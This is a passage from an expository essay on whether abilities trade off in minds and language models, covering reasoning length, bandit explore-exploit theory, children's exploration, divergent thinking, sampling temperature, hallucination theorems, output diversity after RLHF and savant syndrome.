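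When the researchers put 8 or 16 students with their real grades into the prompt, the models went back to relying on study time, and the loss from longer reasoning largely disappeared. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a training method that addresses the same problem in models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply with longer reasoning, and after ordinary training on correct answers, longer reasoning gave no clear benefit. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%.

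There is one argument that some loss is unavoidable. Gema and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Wu and colleagues that accuracy falls once a chain of reasoning passes a best length. For instance, if each step has a 1% chance of an error that the model never catches, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors only 37% of the time. But this is a reason for the model to stop at the best length. It would be a tradeoff between abilities only if learning to solve hard problems made a model worse at stopping on easy ones, and remedies of this kind give some reason to think it doesn't have to.

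### Models that choose their own thinking time

An ideal model would answer easy questions quickly and spend longer on questions where more thinking improves the answer. Models from 2025 often did this badly. Studies that Gema and colleagues review found that reasoning models used far more tokens than ordinary language models on simple arithmetic, with little gain in accuracy. One of these studies found that models tended to reason longer on simple problems and less on complex ones. In another, models reduced their effort as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi became harder.

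Training can help a model choose how long to reason. In the audio study, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with a penalty for inefficient reasoning, slightly higher than without it. At that peak, the reasoning chains were only about 35 to 40 tokens long.

Comparing two effort settings gives a rough idea of how much accuracy could improve if the setting were chosen separately for each problem. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows which of 120 public puzzles from the second ARC test the model solved at high and at max effort. It solved 106 at both settings, 8 only at max and 3 only at high. Choosing the better setting for each puzzle would have solved 117, compared with 114 for always using max. This gain of three puzzles may overstate the benefit, because two runs at the same setting can also differ by chance.

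Even if a model could choose perfectly when to stop thinking, an effort setting would still be useful, because the best time to stop depends on the goal, as does a person's best threshold for making a decision. Someone waiting for a reply in conversation and someone checking a proof overnight could reasonably want different amounts of thinking on the same question.

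## Exploring new options and exploiting known ones

Thinking longer can't supply facts that a mind has never observed. Someone choosing between a favorite restaurant and a new one has to eat at the new one to find out how good it is. Trying the new restaurant is *exploration*, and going back to the favorite is *exploitation*. Exploring means giving up a reliable reward to get information, and exploiting means the reverse.

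### Slot machines and regret

Mathematicians study the choice between exploring new options and exploiting known ones by imagining a row of slot machines. They call this the *multi-armed bandit problem*, because Americans sometimes call a slot machine a "one-armed bandit". Each machine pays off at its own fixed rate, which the player doesn't know. On each turn the player chooses one machine and sees only what that machine pays. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson on clinical trials, where doctors have to decide which treatment to give the next patient. Choosing which advertisement to show a website's next visitor is much the same problem.

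A player's *regret* is the reward lost, on average, compared with always playing the best machine. Suppose one machine pays a coin on 60% of plays and another on 50%. Each play of the worse machine costs 0.1 coins on average, so someone who alternates between them for 10,000 plays has a regret of 500 coins.

Pure exploitation can be worse. Suppose a player tries each machine once and then always picks the one with the higher average. One time in five, the worse machine pays on its first play and the better one doesn't. The better machine's average is then zero, and the other's always stays above zero, so the player never goes back to the better machine and loses about 1,000 coins.

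A more careful player could test both machines equally and then stay with the one that did better. The table shows approximate results for this strategy over 10,000 plays.

| Test plays per machine | Chance of choosing the worse machine | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 85 |
| 300 | 0.7% | 36 |
| 500 | 0.07% | 51 |

With too few tests the player often commits to the wrong machine, and with too many the tests themselves cost more than they save.

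Better strategies don't fix the number of tests in advance. The *upper confidence bound* strategy, or UCB, gives each machine a score equal to its average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the machine with the highest score. In one version the bonus is √(ln t / s), where t is the total number of plays, s is the number of plays on that machine and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose after 1,000 plays one machine has an average of 0.60 over 900 plays and another has 0.50 over 100. Their scores are 0.69 and 0.76, so the player tries the second machine again despite its lower average. As the player uses that machine more, its bonus shrinks, and the player returns to it less often.

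### How little a player can lose

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret has to keep growing, however clever the strategy. Their result covers strategies that cope with every possible set of payoff rates, in the sense that the number of plays on any inferior machine grows more slowly than any power of the total. Take two machines with payoff rates p and q, where q is higher, and let T be the number of plays. As T grows without limit, the ratio of regret to ln T can't settle below

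(q − p) / kl(p, q), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The quantity kl(p, q) measures the average evidence from one play of the worse machine that its rate is below q. For rates of 50% and 60% it is 0.0204, so the leading term of the regret is about (0.1 / 0.0204) × ln T, or 4.9 × ln T. For 10,000 plays this is roughly 45 coins, compared with the 6,000 that the better machine would pay on average. For a million plays it is 68. With more than two machines, each inferior one adds a term.

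The logarithm comes from the need to rule out bad luck. Suppose the machine that looks worse really pays out on slightly more than 60% of plays. The probability that a run of s plays would still make it look like a 50% machine is roughly e^(−0.0204s). A player who abandoned the machine after such a run would lose reward on nearly all the remaining plays, so this probability has to be as low as about 1 in T. That takes about ln T / 0.0204 plays, or 451 when T is 10,000. At an average loss of 0.1 coins per play, the total loss is about 45 coins.

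This figure describes the long run and isn't a strict minimum for 10,000 plays. After 100 plays, the leading term is about 23, although someone who chose the worse machine every time would have lost only 10. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) identifies a negative correction to the leading term that grows like ln(ln T), so the true figure can be lower. The plan with 300 tests per machine also loses less than 45 coins, but only because that number of tests suits these two rates and 10,000 plays. Over a million plays, its 0.7% chance of choosing the wrong machine would raise the regret to about 700.

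More computation doesn't lower the Lai–Robbins bound, because the player is limited by a lack of data. It can still affect how far a player's regret is above the bound. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that working out the best possible choices is intractable in most cases. But simple rules do very well. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a refinement of UCB, called KL-UCB, whose regret can be made arbitrarily close to the bound's leading term. KL-UCB also has a better guarantee than ordinary UCB whenever payoffs lie within a fixed range, so one way of exploring can be better than another despite the tradeoff.

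Prior knowledge can reduce regret too. Someone who knew that one machine paid out 60% of the time and the other 50%, but not which was which, would learn about both machines from every play. Playing the better machine would help confirm that it was better, without adding regret. The bound doesn't apply to this player, who doesn't need to be ready for every possible pair of rates. So if two people think equally fast, the one who knows more about slot machines can lose less.

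### Earning along the way or choosing well at the end

Regret includes all the reward lost during learning, but sometimes only the final choice matters. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts trials of treatments for a severe disease with tests of a skin cream. In the trials, each wrong treatment harms a sick patient. A cosmetics company tests several formulas before it sells one, and a poor formula costs no more to test than a good one. The company therefore cares about *simple regret*, the gap between the best option and the one it finally chooses.

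Bubeck and colleagues prove that a strategy with very low regret during learning must do worse, in the long run, at naming the best machine. Suppose a strategy guarantees that its regret after n plays is at most a constant times ε(n), whatever the machines. Then for any three or more machines with different payoff rates, none of which pays every time, there is some arrangement of them in which the average simple regret is at least

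(Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n)).

Here Δ is the gap between the best two machines, and D is a constant that depends on the machines. For a strategy such as UCB, ε(n) is ln n, so simple regret can't fall faster than a power of n. If the player instead tests all machines equally and then names the one with the highest average, simple regret falls exponentially.

The proof relies on an unlucky case in which the best and worst machines have both paid nothing. The player can't tell them apart, so in some arrangements of the machines the player will pass over the best one. A player who keeps regret low soon rarely plays a machine that pays nothing, so this misleading record remains fairly likely, whereas testing all the machines equally makes it very unlikely.

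The low-regret strategy can still be more likely to name the best machine for a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that its chance of naming the wrong machine after n plays is 1/n, and the equal tester's is e^(−n/1000). After 1,000 plays, the low-regret strategy has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the equal tester has a 37% chance. After 20,000 plays, the chances are 1 in 20,000 and about 1 in 500 million. In simulations with 20 machines, Bubeck and colleagues found that UCB did better at moderate numbers of plays, because it quickly concentrated on the promising machines while the equal tester kept trying all 20.

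The theorem describes a conflict between two goals, and the same person can pursue either. A company that ran both cosmetic tests and clinical trials could use equal testing for the creams and UCB for the patients. A player can also make progress on both goals at once. Bubeck and colleagues construct a schedule in which the player makes one exploring play before each run of the best option found so far, and the runs last one play, then two, then three, and so on. In 10,000 plays the player explores about 140 times, yet both the average loss per play and the simple regret shrink toward zero as play continues. The conflict is over how quickly each can shrink.

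### How people adjust to the choices they have left

Exploration is worth more when there are many chances left to use what it reveals. Suppose one machine always pays 50 points and another always pays either 36 or 60, with equal chances. With one choice left, the known machine is better, because the unknown one pays 48 on average. With six choices left, it is better to try the unknown machine first and then use whichever machine pays more. The first choice earns 48 points on average, and the other five earn either 60 or 50 each, for an average total of 323, compared with 300 for staying with the known machine.

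Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, tested whether people respond to this difference, using what psychologists now call the horizon task. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes a version with two slot machines, each with payoffs that vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8 points. Each game lasts 5 or 10 choices. The experimenter dictates the first four, so the player has either one free choice or six.

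The dictated choices also control what the player knows. In some games the player sees one payoff from one machine and three from the other. If players choose the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, they are seeking information, which the researchers call *directed exploration*. In other games the player sees two payoffs from each machine. If players then choose the machine with the lower average more often when they have six choices left, their choices have become more variable, which is *random exploration*. The games with one free choice serve as a baseline because some people like or dislike uncertainty however many choices remain, and a liking for the unfamiliar could otherwise be mistaken for exploration.

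Wilson and colleagues concluded that people use both kinds of exploration and can control both. How much people explore therefore depends at least partly on how they adjust to the number of choices left, much as they raise their decision threshold when the pace is slow.

Directed and random exploration seem to depend on different mechanisms. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, researchers used magnetic pulses to stimulate an area at the front of the brain and found that this area contributes only to directed exploration. A person could therefore be good at one kind and poor at the other, but these results don't suggest that being good at one makes a person worse at the other.

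### Children who explore more and earn less

Young children may balance exploring and exploiting differently from adults. Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used a game in which caution prevents learning. Players saw 16 blocks, one at a time, each with black or white spots or stripes. Some blocks were "zaffs", which made a machine light up with a happy face. Players started with four stars or stickers, gained one for each zaff they put on the machine and lost two for each block that wasn't a zaff. If they put a block aside, their total stayed the same, but they learned nothing about the block.

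In one version, every block was a zaff except the white striped ones. A player who loses two stars on a white striped block may decide that all white blocks are bad, avoid the white spotted ones too, and never discover the mistake. Liquin and Gopnik call this a "learning trap", a term from earlier research on adults. In their first study, with 42 adults, 10% ended with the correct rule and 69% with a simpler rule based on color or pattern alone.

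A later study compared 64 children aged 4 to 7 with 45 adults. On the first four blocks, players also guessed whether each block was a zaff before they saw the result.

| Age group | Share of zaffs tried | Estimated chance of trying a block they expected not to be a zaff | Average final stars or stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 years | 89% | 76% | 8.75 |
| 6–7 years | 77% | 29% | 10.53 |
| Adults | 70% | 6% | 11.16 |

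Children and adults made similar guesses, but the children were much more willing to try a block they expected to reduce their earnings. They also learned more. The odds of reporting the correct rule rather than a simpler one were about ten times as high for the younger children as for adults, and three times as high for the older children. Exploring more left the younger children with significantly lower earnings than the adults, but the older children's earnings weren't significantly different from the adults'. The learning advantage was also narrow, since the differences between children and adults were no longer significant when players judged blocks with a new background color.

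Liquin and Gopnik ran another study, in which players could not choose which blocks to test, to find out whether children simply prefer complicated rules. Among 4- and 5-year-olds, 59% gave the correct rule after testing all four kinds of block, compared with 16% after testing only three kinds, as adults typically do. The figures for adults were 43% and 6%. So the children's advantage came mostly from the evidence they collected, and adults with the same evidence learned in much the same way.

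A player can do well at both learning and earning in this game, although these results look like a tradeoff between the two. Someone who tries each of the four kinds of block once gains three stars, loses two, and then knows the rule. If they try only zaffs from then on, they finish with 14 stars, well above every group's average. Using a simpler rule perfectly would earn 12. The 14-star plan relies on the assumption that blocks with the same color and pattern always behave alike, which was true in this game.

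Some of the younger children's losses also had nothing to do with learning. Even after the experimenters told players the correct rule and let them choose again, the children avoided only 43% of the blocks that weren't zaffs, while adults avoided 93%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the children played in person for stickers and the adults played online for two cents a star. Either group might have explored differently for the other's prize.

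Childhood exploration may have other benefits that a game with 16 blocks can't measure. Liquin and Gopnik cite evidence that children aged 5 to 12 are more likely than adults to notice when the rewards in a bandit task change. But they also cite a study in which adults were better than young adolescents at exploring when the information would be useful later, the skill that the horizon task measures.

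### Language models as explorers

A language model can play the same games *in context*, meaning its parameters stay fixed and it learns about the machines only from the record of plays in its prompt. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked whether models can explore this way. Unlike a UCB program, a language model also starts with expectations from its training.

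*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that such expectations bias how models explore and exploit. When options have names, the meanings of those names can influence the choice before any payoffs are seen. Suppose the 50% machine has an attractive name, and a player counts that name as 100 imaginary plays with an 80% payoff rate. It would take 200 real plays for the estimate to fall to 60%, at a cost of 20 coins. If the name pointed to the right machine, it would save coins instead, so whether the habit helps depends on the game.

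Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, used a game that requires this kind of knowledge. In *Little Alchemy 2*, players start with water, fire, earth and air and try to combine them into new elements. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3%) produce anything. The researchers compared models with 29,493 people, who had made about 159 attempts each on average. With so few attempts, a player has to guess from the meanings of the words which combinations are promising.

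Pan and colleagues attribute the models' weak exploration to thinking too fast. This doesn't conflict with the Lai–Robbins bound, which concerns noisy slot machines, where a player has to repeat the same test many times and thinking can't replace the repetitions. In the alchemy game, a combination always gives the same result, so one attempt at it is enough, and more thought can help a player choose which to attempt. If Pan and colleagues are right, a model that did more computation before each attempt should do better, and the models' weakness would come partly from how much computation they were set to use.

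Models have improved since then at discovering rules by acting, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the games of the third ARC test show. Those results don't measure how Astra would divide 10,000 plays between two noisy machines. But a model that can run code doesn't need to work out the split in its own reasoning, because it can write the UCB rule in a few lines. It could use its general knowledge to pick the options worth testing, and the program to set how often to test each one.

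## Originality and reliability in people and language models

A *reliable* mind consistently gives correct or workable answers, and an *original* one gives uncommon answers that still work. Offering an unfamiliar idea can lead to a mistake, just as trying an unfamiliar option can reduce a player's reward. If each gain in originality reduced reliability, no mind could be best at both, which would support Kelly's premise.

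### Intelligence and divergent thinking

Psychologists measure part of originality with tests of *divergent thinking*, the ability to come up with many different solutions. In the most common test, the Alternate Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Scorers count the ideas or rate how original they are. Most questions on intelligence tests, by contrast, have one right answer. If originality made people less likely to get things right, those who did well on one kind of test would tend to do badly on the other.

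People with higher intelligence scores tend to do slightly better on divergent thinking tasks, which ask for many different ideas. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants. The average correlation, corrected for measurement error, was 0.25, so differences in one score account for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.20 when scorers counted ideas and higher when they rated originality. It was highest, up to 0.37, when researchers presented the tasks as tests and asked for creative ideas.

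When researchers presented the tasks as games, the correlation wasn't significantly different from zero, so part of the link may come from how people cope with tests. An earlier meta-analysis by Kim found no significant difference between the correlation below an IQ of about 120 (0.235) and the correlation above it (0.201), although some psychologists suspect that intelligence stops helping above that level.

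Divergent thinking is only one part of creativity. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and people's creative achievements across 30 studies. The correlation was stronger for science than for the arts. It's unclear how far intelligence tests and divergent thinking tests measure different things. Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, gave people both kinds of test and compared nine models of how the scores might be related, but none fitted well.

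As with speed and accuracy, a positive correlation across people can hide a tradeoff within each person. In research that Gerwig and colleagues cite, people told to come up with creative ideas had better ideas than people told to come up with many. So the balance between quantity and quality of ideas is at least partly adjustable.

### Weak filtering in creative achievers

The best-known evidence that originality has a mental drawback concerns *latent inhibition*, in which people who have learned to ignore something because it never mattered are slower to notice when it starts to matter. The effect is weaker in some people, perhaps because their attention is "leaky" and they never fully ignored it.

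In 2003, Carson and colleagues linked weak latent inhibition to creative achievement in a sample of Harvard undergraduates. According to *Creativity and schizophrenia spectrum disorders across the arts and sciences*, the most eminent achievers were seven times more likely to have weak latent inhibition. Even with a ratio this high, most people with weak latent inhibition may not be eminent. Suppose that 10 of 200 students are eminent, and that 7 of those 10 have weak latent inhibition, compared with 19 of the other 190. The rate is seven times as high among the eminent students, but 19 of the 26 students with weak latent inhibition are not eminent.

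Researchers have also found reduced latent inhibition in the acute phase of schizophrenia. Carson argues that weak filtering lets more material into awareness, where a person can combine it into new ideas. Extremely weak filtering makes someone vulnerable to disordered thinking, but strong reasoning and working memory help protect against this. Harvard undergraduates probably have more of this protection than most people, so the 2003 result may not apply to everyone.

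Later evidence is mixed. *The relationship between latent inhibition, divergent thinking, and eyewitness memory* supports the link. Participants who found it easier to learn about something that had earlier been irrelevant did better on the Alternate Uses Task. The control group didn't show this association, which makes it less likely that creative people were simply better at the learning task. But *Creativity in the Predominantly Inattentive and Combined Presentations of ADHD in Adults* describes some studies that link divergent thinking to poor inhibition and others that link it to good inhibition, which may help people suppress obvious ideas.

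These results may not conflict, because latent inhibition and the deliberate suppression of an obvious response are different abilities. A person could filter weakly and still be good at rejecting the first idea that comes to mind. To show a tradeoff between originality and reliability, researchers would have to measure how much weak filtering hurts the same people's performance on tasks where distraction leads to mistakes.

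### Temperature

In language models, a single number controls part of the balance between variety and reliability. A model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The *temperature*, T, is a number by which the software first divides the scores:

Probability of an option = exp(score / T) / (the sum of exp(score / T) over all options)

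Suppose three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at every step. The last column gives the probability that a ten-token passage never includes the lowest-scoring option.

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Ten tokens without the lowest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 85% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 13% |

How much a high temperature hurts depends on the question. If only the top option is correct, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 cuts accuracy on that token from 87% to 51%. If all three options are good ways to begin a poem, the same change adds variety without making the output worse. If the top option is wrong, a low temperature makes the model repeat the mistake more often.

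Temperature is a setting that changes the options' probabilities but not their order, while the scores depend on what the model has learned. Suppose the option with a score of 0 is a mistake and the other two are good. A better model might score the two good options at 2 each and the mistake at −3. At a temperature of 1, it would choose each good option about half the time and the mistake 0.3% of the time. It would be both more varied and more reliable than the first model is at any temperature in the table.

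### Why calibrated models make things up

Changing a model's temperature can't give it a fact it hasn't learned. Researchers call a model's fluent but false statements *hallucinations*. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some models have to produce them at a certain rate even if their training data contain no errors.

Their result applies to *calibrated* models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that probability in real text. Models tend to become calibrated during *pretraining*, when they learn to predict a large collection of text, because a calibrated model predicts better.

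The argument concerns arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a model trains on a million true posts, each about one lunch, and 200,000 of these lunches appear only once.

1. If someone removed one post at random, there would be a 20% chance that the lunch it describes appeared nowhere else in the collection. So the chance that the next post from the same source describes a new lunch is also about 20%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
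2. A calibrated model therefore gives a total probability of about 20% to lunches that were not in its training data.
3. Nothing in the data indicates which of these lunches really happened, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones.
4. So nearly all of this 20% falls on false statements.

The exact result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

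where n is the number of training documents. If there are a million possible falsehoods for each fact, a perfectly calibrated model in the lunch example has a hallucination rate of at least 19.3%. The facts seen once are only a measure of how much is missing. The model may remember all of those lunches correctly and make up others.

The proof assumes that documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and that they would turn up equally often on average. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the last assumption, the bound no longer rules anything out if the training set is too large. With 10,000 facts and a billion unseen statements, that happens at about 100,000 documents.

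The bound also doesn't apply to every kind of fact. Einstein's birthday appears many times in any large collection of text, and a model can learn the rules of arithmetic, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get either wrong. Kalai and Vempala argue that the same is true of references to published articles, which usually appear in several places.

### Answering "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. They also constructed a calibrated model with an error rate close to this minimum, so the bound can't be much higher. As an illustration, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times,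 telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Calibration is the condition that a developer can give up. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated, because it doesn't reproduce the variety of real text. Models also lose some calibration in *post-training*, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to be useful. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before this stage and less so afterwards.

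Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining hallucination on the way developers test models. Suppose a model is certain of the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others. If it guesses, it gets 79 right and 21 wrong on average. If it says "I don't know" when unsure, it gets 70 right and none wrong. A test that gives a point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise gives the model a higher score for guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

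### Why valid examples aren't enough

A model that says "I don't know" too often is reliable but not very varied. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed that a program usually can't become both perfectly reliable and perfectly varied, even if it keeps getting more valid examples.

Suppose a company labels its parts with whole numbers, and either every whole number is a valid label or every one except one is. A program receives valid labels drawn at random and has to produce new ones. If 4,071 hasn't appeared, it may be the invalid label or just a rare one. The program may make a mistake if it produces 4,071, or leave out a valid label if it never does. More examples may settle the question for 4,071, but other numbers will always be missing from the examples.

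Kalavasis and colleagues define the two goals by everything a program could produce. A program is *valid* in the long run if the chance that it can produce anything wrong falls to zero as it sees more examples. It has full *breadth* if the chance that it can produce every valid statement it hasn't already seen rises to one. The program starts with a list of possible sets of valid statements, one of which is the true set. The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered.

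The proof uses older work by Gold and Angluin on learning languages. They showed that, for most interesting lists, no method can identify the true set from valid examples alone. But if a program were always valid and fully varied, someone could identify the true set by checking which statements the program could produce. In the example, checking whether it could produce 4,071 would show whether that label was valid. So no such program can exist for these lists.

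This proof covers only programs for which it is possible to check whether they could produce a given statement. Any program that writes one token at a time qualifies, including a language model that uses tools such as a code interpreter. Later work by Charikar and Pabbaraju, and by others, removed this restriction for a wide range of lists.

In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that, for any list of this kind, a program can eventually produce only new and valid statements if it gives up some variety. The loss can be tiny. In the example, the program could always leave out the lowest label that hasn't appeared. If one label is invalid, all the lower ones will eventually appear, and from then on the program will leave out only the invalid one. If every label is valid, the program will always leave out one valid label, though which one may change. The theorem shows that a program can't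 be perfect, but not how far it must fall short.

Letting the program say "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem, because a program that declines to produce a valid label has lost variety. If someone also supplies a growing list of invalid labels, the program can treat every number as valid until it appears on that list. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such negative examples let a program achieve both goals for any list of possible sets. They see this as a reason for post-training with human feedback, since people can mark bad answers as well as good ones.

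### Loss of variety after training

Post-training with human feedback seems to make a language model's responses less varied. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce responses like the ones people prefer. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with RLHF coped better with unfamiliar kinds of input than models trained only to imitate good responses, but their output was less diverse.

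Those models were from 2023. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one proposed cause of the loss, which is that the people who compare responses tend to prefer familiar text to equally good but unusual text. If so, the loss comes partly from what people reward, and negative examples need not be a cause.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether more recent models lack variety. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. To compare responses, they turned each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two embeddings have a similarity near 1 if the texts mean nearly the same thing and near 0 if they are unrelated.

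When one model answered the same request 50 times, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote identical mottos for a social media page. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 while excluding very unlikely tokens reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

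In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these figures need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues note for reference that responses to unrelated requests have similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. But two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, between 20% and 32% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not account for all of the similarity.

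Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. Jiang and colleagues had described two visible groups of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant idea and many rare ones. In their sample, 80.5% of responses compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor and 13.6% to a weaver. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some responses offered several metaphors. Responses about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

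The models clearly favor the river metaphor, but neither study collected metaphors about time from people. If most people would also choose the river, a model that does so is no less original than a typical person. Even then, a model that answers millions of people could spread the same phrase more widely than any one writer.

### Getting the variety back

The rarer metaphors already appear in the models' responses, so a user may be able to bring them out without new training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. In one such method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each, then picks one at random. For example, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee in one prompt instead of asking for a joke five times.

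Simpler requests may work just as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers allowed, OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 78% with Verbalized Sampling. For the smaller model Llama 8B, the figures were 92% and 89%. The questions had lists of correct answers, so the test doesn't show which method gives better jokes.

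Other researchers are changing how they train models. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to give different kinds of response depending on a special token in its input, so a user can change the token to ask for a different kind. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a method with a similar aim kept responses varied during further training on mathematics and programming. Variety can improve reliability in these subjects, because a model that keeps repeating its mistakes gains little from extra attempts.

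### Settings, training choices and theorems

People can adjust a model's temperature, the wording of its prompt and how confident it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that test instructions should specify the confidence required. For example, a test might give one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and minus nine for a mistake, so that guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. Under this scoring, the model that guessed on its 30 uncertain questions would score −110, and the model that declined to guess would score 70.

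If tests penalize wrong answers by different amounts but don't state the penalty, no single model will be best on all of them unless it is always right, because a cautious model will score higher when the penalty is large and a bolder one when it is small. If the tests state the penalty, one model can be best on all of them by adjusting its caution to each test. Two models might therefore seem impossible to rank only because each has a fixed level of caution.

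The loss of variety after post-training seems to result from training choices, since it depends on what developers reward. Models can often still produce the rarer ideas. So far, the evidence for remedies comes mostly from measures of variety, and it doesn't establish that a model can recover all its variety without losing any quality.

The theorems apply to models of any size. More computation doesn't let a program determine whether 4,071 is a valid label, and more valid examples don't remove the problem. But the theorems depend on assumptions that developers can change by dropping calibration or supplying negative examples. People also learn from being corrected, and Kalai and colleagues remark that someone who makes up birthdays will soon be embarrassed. Kalavasis and colleagues left open how much variety a program that learns only from valid examples must lose to keep its errors below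 a given rate.

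## Savants and exceptional memory

People with *savant syndrome* have a disability that affects the mind, such as autism or a brain injury, and a skill far above the rest of their abilities. They look like the clearest human example of Kelly's premise because one person has both a great strength and a great weakness, but they support it only if the two result from a tradeoff and don't just occur together. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig have used savants as evidence that exceptional abilities do involve tradeoffs.

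### Who counts as a savant

Most savant skills are in music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial tasks, or *calendar calculation*, which means naming the day of the week for any date. The psychiatrist Treffert (2013) writes in *Savant Syndrome* that a deep but narrow memory always accompanies the skill. The most common kind of savant memorizes things like sports trivia, license plates or bus schedules. The rarest kind, which Treffert calls "prodigious", has a skill that would be exceptional in anyone.

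Estimates of how common savants are depend on how much of this range researchers include and whom they ask. Treffert puts the rate at about 1 in 10 among autistic people. *Savant skills in autism* (Howlin, Goode and colleagues, 2009) relied on parents' reports about 137 autistic people, and *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) cites it for a rate of up to 37%. Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children* gives a range of 10% to 63% for published estimates.

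Treffert also reports that about 1 in 1,400 people with other mental disabilities are savants, and that about half of all savants are autistic. These figures are inconsistent with a rate of 1 in 10 among autistic people. For the two groups to include equal numbers of savants, the other disabilities would have to be 140 times as common as autism. If 1% of people are autistic, that would be more than the whole population. The figures may be based on different levels of skill, or on older and narrower definitions of autism.

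If savant skills came from a tradeoff with disability itself, savants should be common among people with all kinds of serious mental disability. A large gap in savant rates between autism and other disabilities would then be hard to explain.

### How savants do on general tests

Treffert writes that most savants have IQs between 50 and 70, but that some score 125 or higher. The people in the study by Howlin and colleagues ranged from severe intellectual impairment to superior ability.

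Low scores can also exaggerate a savant's weakness. The blind pianist Leslie Lemke scored 58 on the verbal part of an IQ test and could not take the rest, which requires sight. At one concert he played an unfamiliar piece along with another pianist, about three seconds behind.

It is more useful to compare savants with other people who have the same disability. If having a savant skill reduced general ability, savants should score lower on intelligence tests than the rest of that group. According to Hughes and colleagues, Bölte and Poustka found no difference in standard intelligence between savants and other autistic people. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017) even reports that autistic children with savant skills had better working memory and analytic scores than those without.

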